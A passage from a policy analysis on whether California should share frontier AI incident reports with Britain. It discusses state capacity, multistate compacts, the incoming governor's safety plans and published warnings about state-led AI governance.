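AI companies' threat to leave may matter more than an actual move. Walters (2026) points out in *Artificial intelligence fears and profits play yin-and-yang roles in California politics* that California politicians want tougher AI rules but depend on proceeds from AI stocks for the state budget. A governor facing a deficit has a reason to listen when AI companies complain.

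California also lacks access to some of the information it would need. Federal intelligence agencies may know that a foreign government is trying to steal a model, and some tests for nuclear or biological dangers rely on classified information. State officials cannot demand this information. The US government might have shared some of it with Britain, but Britain could not simply pass it on to California.

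Few people can test advanced models, and California can attract them but has to compete with AI companies to hire them. The Institute for Progress thinks the federal AI testing center needs at least $84 million a year. SB 53 sends incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, which is better known for handling fires and earthquakes. By the time Carnegie published its November report, one of the report's writers had joined that office, another had joined Anthropic, and an adviser had joined OpenAI.

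States could pool their staff to examine AI developers. The Multistate Tax Commission, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1978, audits companies for several states at once, and a similar body could examine developers for California, New York and Illinois. It would not need the power to issue binding rules. It would be easier to defend in court than a joint body with Britain, because the 1978 case concerned an agreement among American states.

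States have cooperated more loosely on AI so far. Connecticut state senator James Maroney brought together more than 100 legislators from over two dozen states to work on common rules, and his draft bill became the template for Colorado's 2024 law, according to Kohler. Mills reported that in September 2026 legislators from California, Illinois and New York jointly urged developers to negotiate a shared pace of development with policymakers and accept independent checks. Neither effort is a compact, and the three states would find it very hard to enforce a shared pace themselves.

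Any agreement would depend on California's next governor and legislature. Newsom vetoed a stricter AI bill in 2024, then revived parts of it by executive order in 2026 (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Neither candidate to succeed him had committed to firm AI safety policies by then (CalMatters, *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines*, 2026).

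The winner, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January 2027. In November he promised to work quickly with the legislature on safety standards, outside verification, full incident reporting and shutdown powers, and said AI companies should not judge their own safety. This helps supporters of a stronger law, but his position became firmer within two months and could change again. A memorandum that Newsom signed in his last weeks would depend on Becerra's cooperation almost immediately. Britain would be wiser to wait until California changes its law to allow the exchange.

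### Should states lead on AI diplomacy?

In a February 2025 paper for Carnegie, Kohler argued that states are already leading, calling them "regulators of first resort" on technologies where Congress has been slow to act. He expected California to face growing pressure to act as a counterweight to Trump, and thought states that attract AI research and companies could gain influence as regulators. But he described the trend as "neither wholly good nor bad" and questioned whether states have the capacity to influence a global industry.

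Spiegel gives an example of a state's foreign contacts helping in an emergency. The California National Guard had trained with Ukraine's military since 1993. When Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukrainian commanders called the Guard within half an hour. Within a day the Guard had a list of the equipment they needed, which it passed to the Pentagon. Spiegel thinks the federal government should ideally have done this itself, but sees value in a backup.

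Ukraine was an easy case because California and Washington wanted the same thing. A binding limit on AI would put them in conflict, while an information exchange is closer to the Ukrainian example. If an AI incident spread across borders and federal officials were slow to respond, it would help for experts in Sacramento and London to know each other already.

Kennedy, Okolo and Grillaert (2025), in *Risks of State-Led AI Governance in a Federal Policy Vacuum*, warn against relying on states. They identify three risks:

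- **Industry pressure:** States, including California, may be less able than the federal government to resist AI companies.
- **Conflicting rules:** Without clear federal direction, states may struggle to govern AI through a patchwork of laws.
- **Weaker diplomacy:** Putting states in front undermines American leadership abroad and harms AI security.

California depends on AI wealth and removed mandatory audits from SB 53 before passing it, both of which support the first warning. The second warning has proved less serious for frontier safety, because California, New York and Illinois passed similar laws. Wu (2025) also criticizes inconsistent state rules but finds federal AI governance fragmented as well, so leaving AI policy entirely to the federal government would not necessarily make it coherent.

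The warning about diplomacy is most convincing for a binding limit on training. A future president might want to offer China a limit on American models in return for a limit on Chinese ones. If California had already restricted many of the leading American developers, the president would have much less to offer. Opponents of state climate policy made a similar argument about emissions, but it is stronger for AI because California accounts for a very large part of the country's frontier AI and only a small part of its emissions.

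That argument hardly applies to incident reports, which a president would not withhold as a bargaining chip. Kennedy and colleagues also wrote just before the United States declined to sign the statement at the Paris AI summit. The Trump administration has since rejected global AI governance, leaving less federal diplomacy for the states to undermine. But the United States still belongs to the network of AI institutes, and British officials might avoid a deal with California that put this cooperation at risk.

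Governors do not seem eager to take over AI diplomacy. In November 2026, a bipartisan group led by the governors of Maryland, Indiana, North Carolina and Utah published its principles in the National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026). Under these principles, the federal government would handle national and international risks, while states would protect their residents and govern how people use AI (Stanciuc, *‘Humans must stay in control’*, 2026). Two months earlier, 23 states had asked Congress to regulate AI, citing dangers to national security and infrastructure (ABC News, *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI*, 2026).

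Maryland and North Carolina belong to the U.S. Climate Alliance, and their governors have promised to pursue the Paris goals without the federal government. On AI, they want the federal government to lead but have not agreed to wait for it. Maryland's Wes Moore said that without federal leadership, "the governors cannot just sit on our hands." Exchanging incident reports with Britain would fit this position, since it could help a state protect its own residents without negotiating on behalf of the country.
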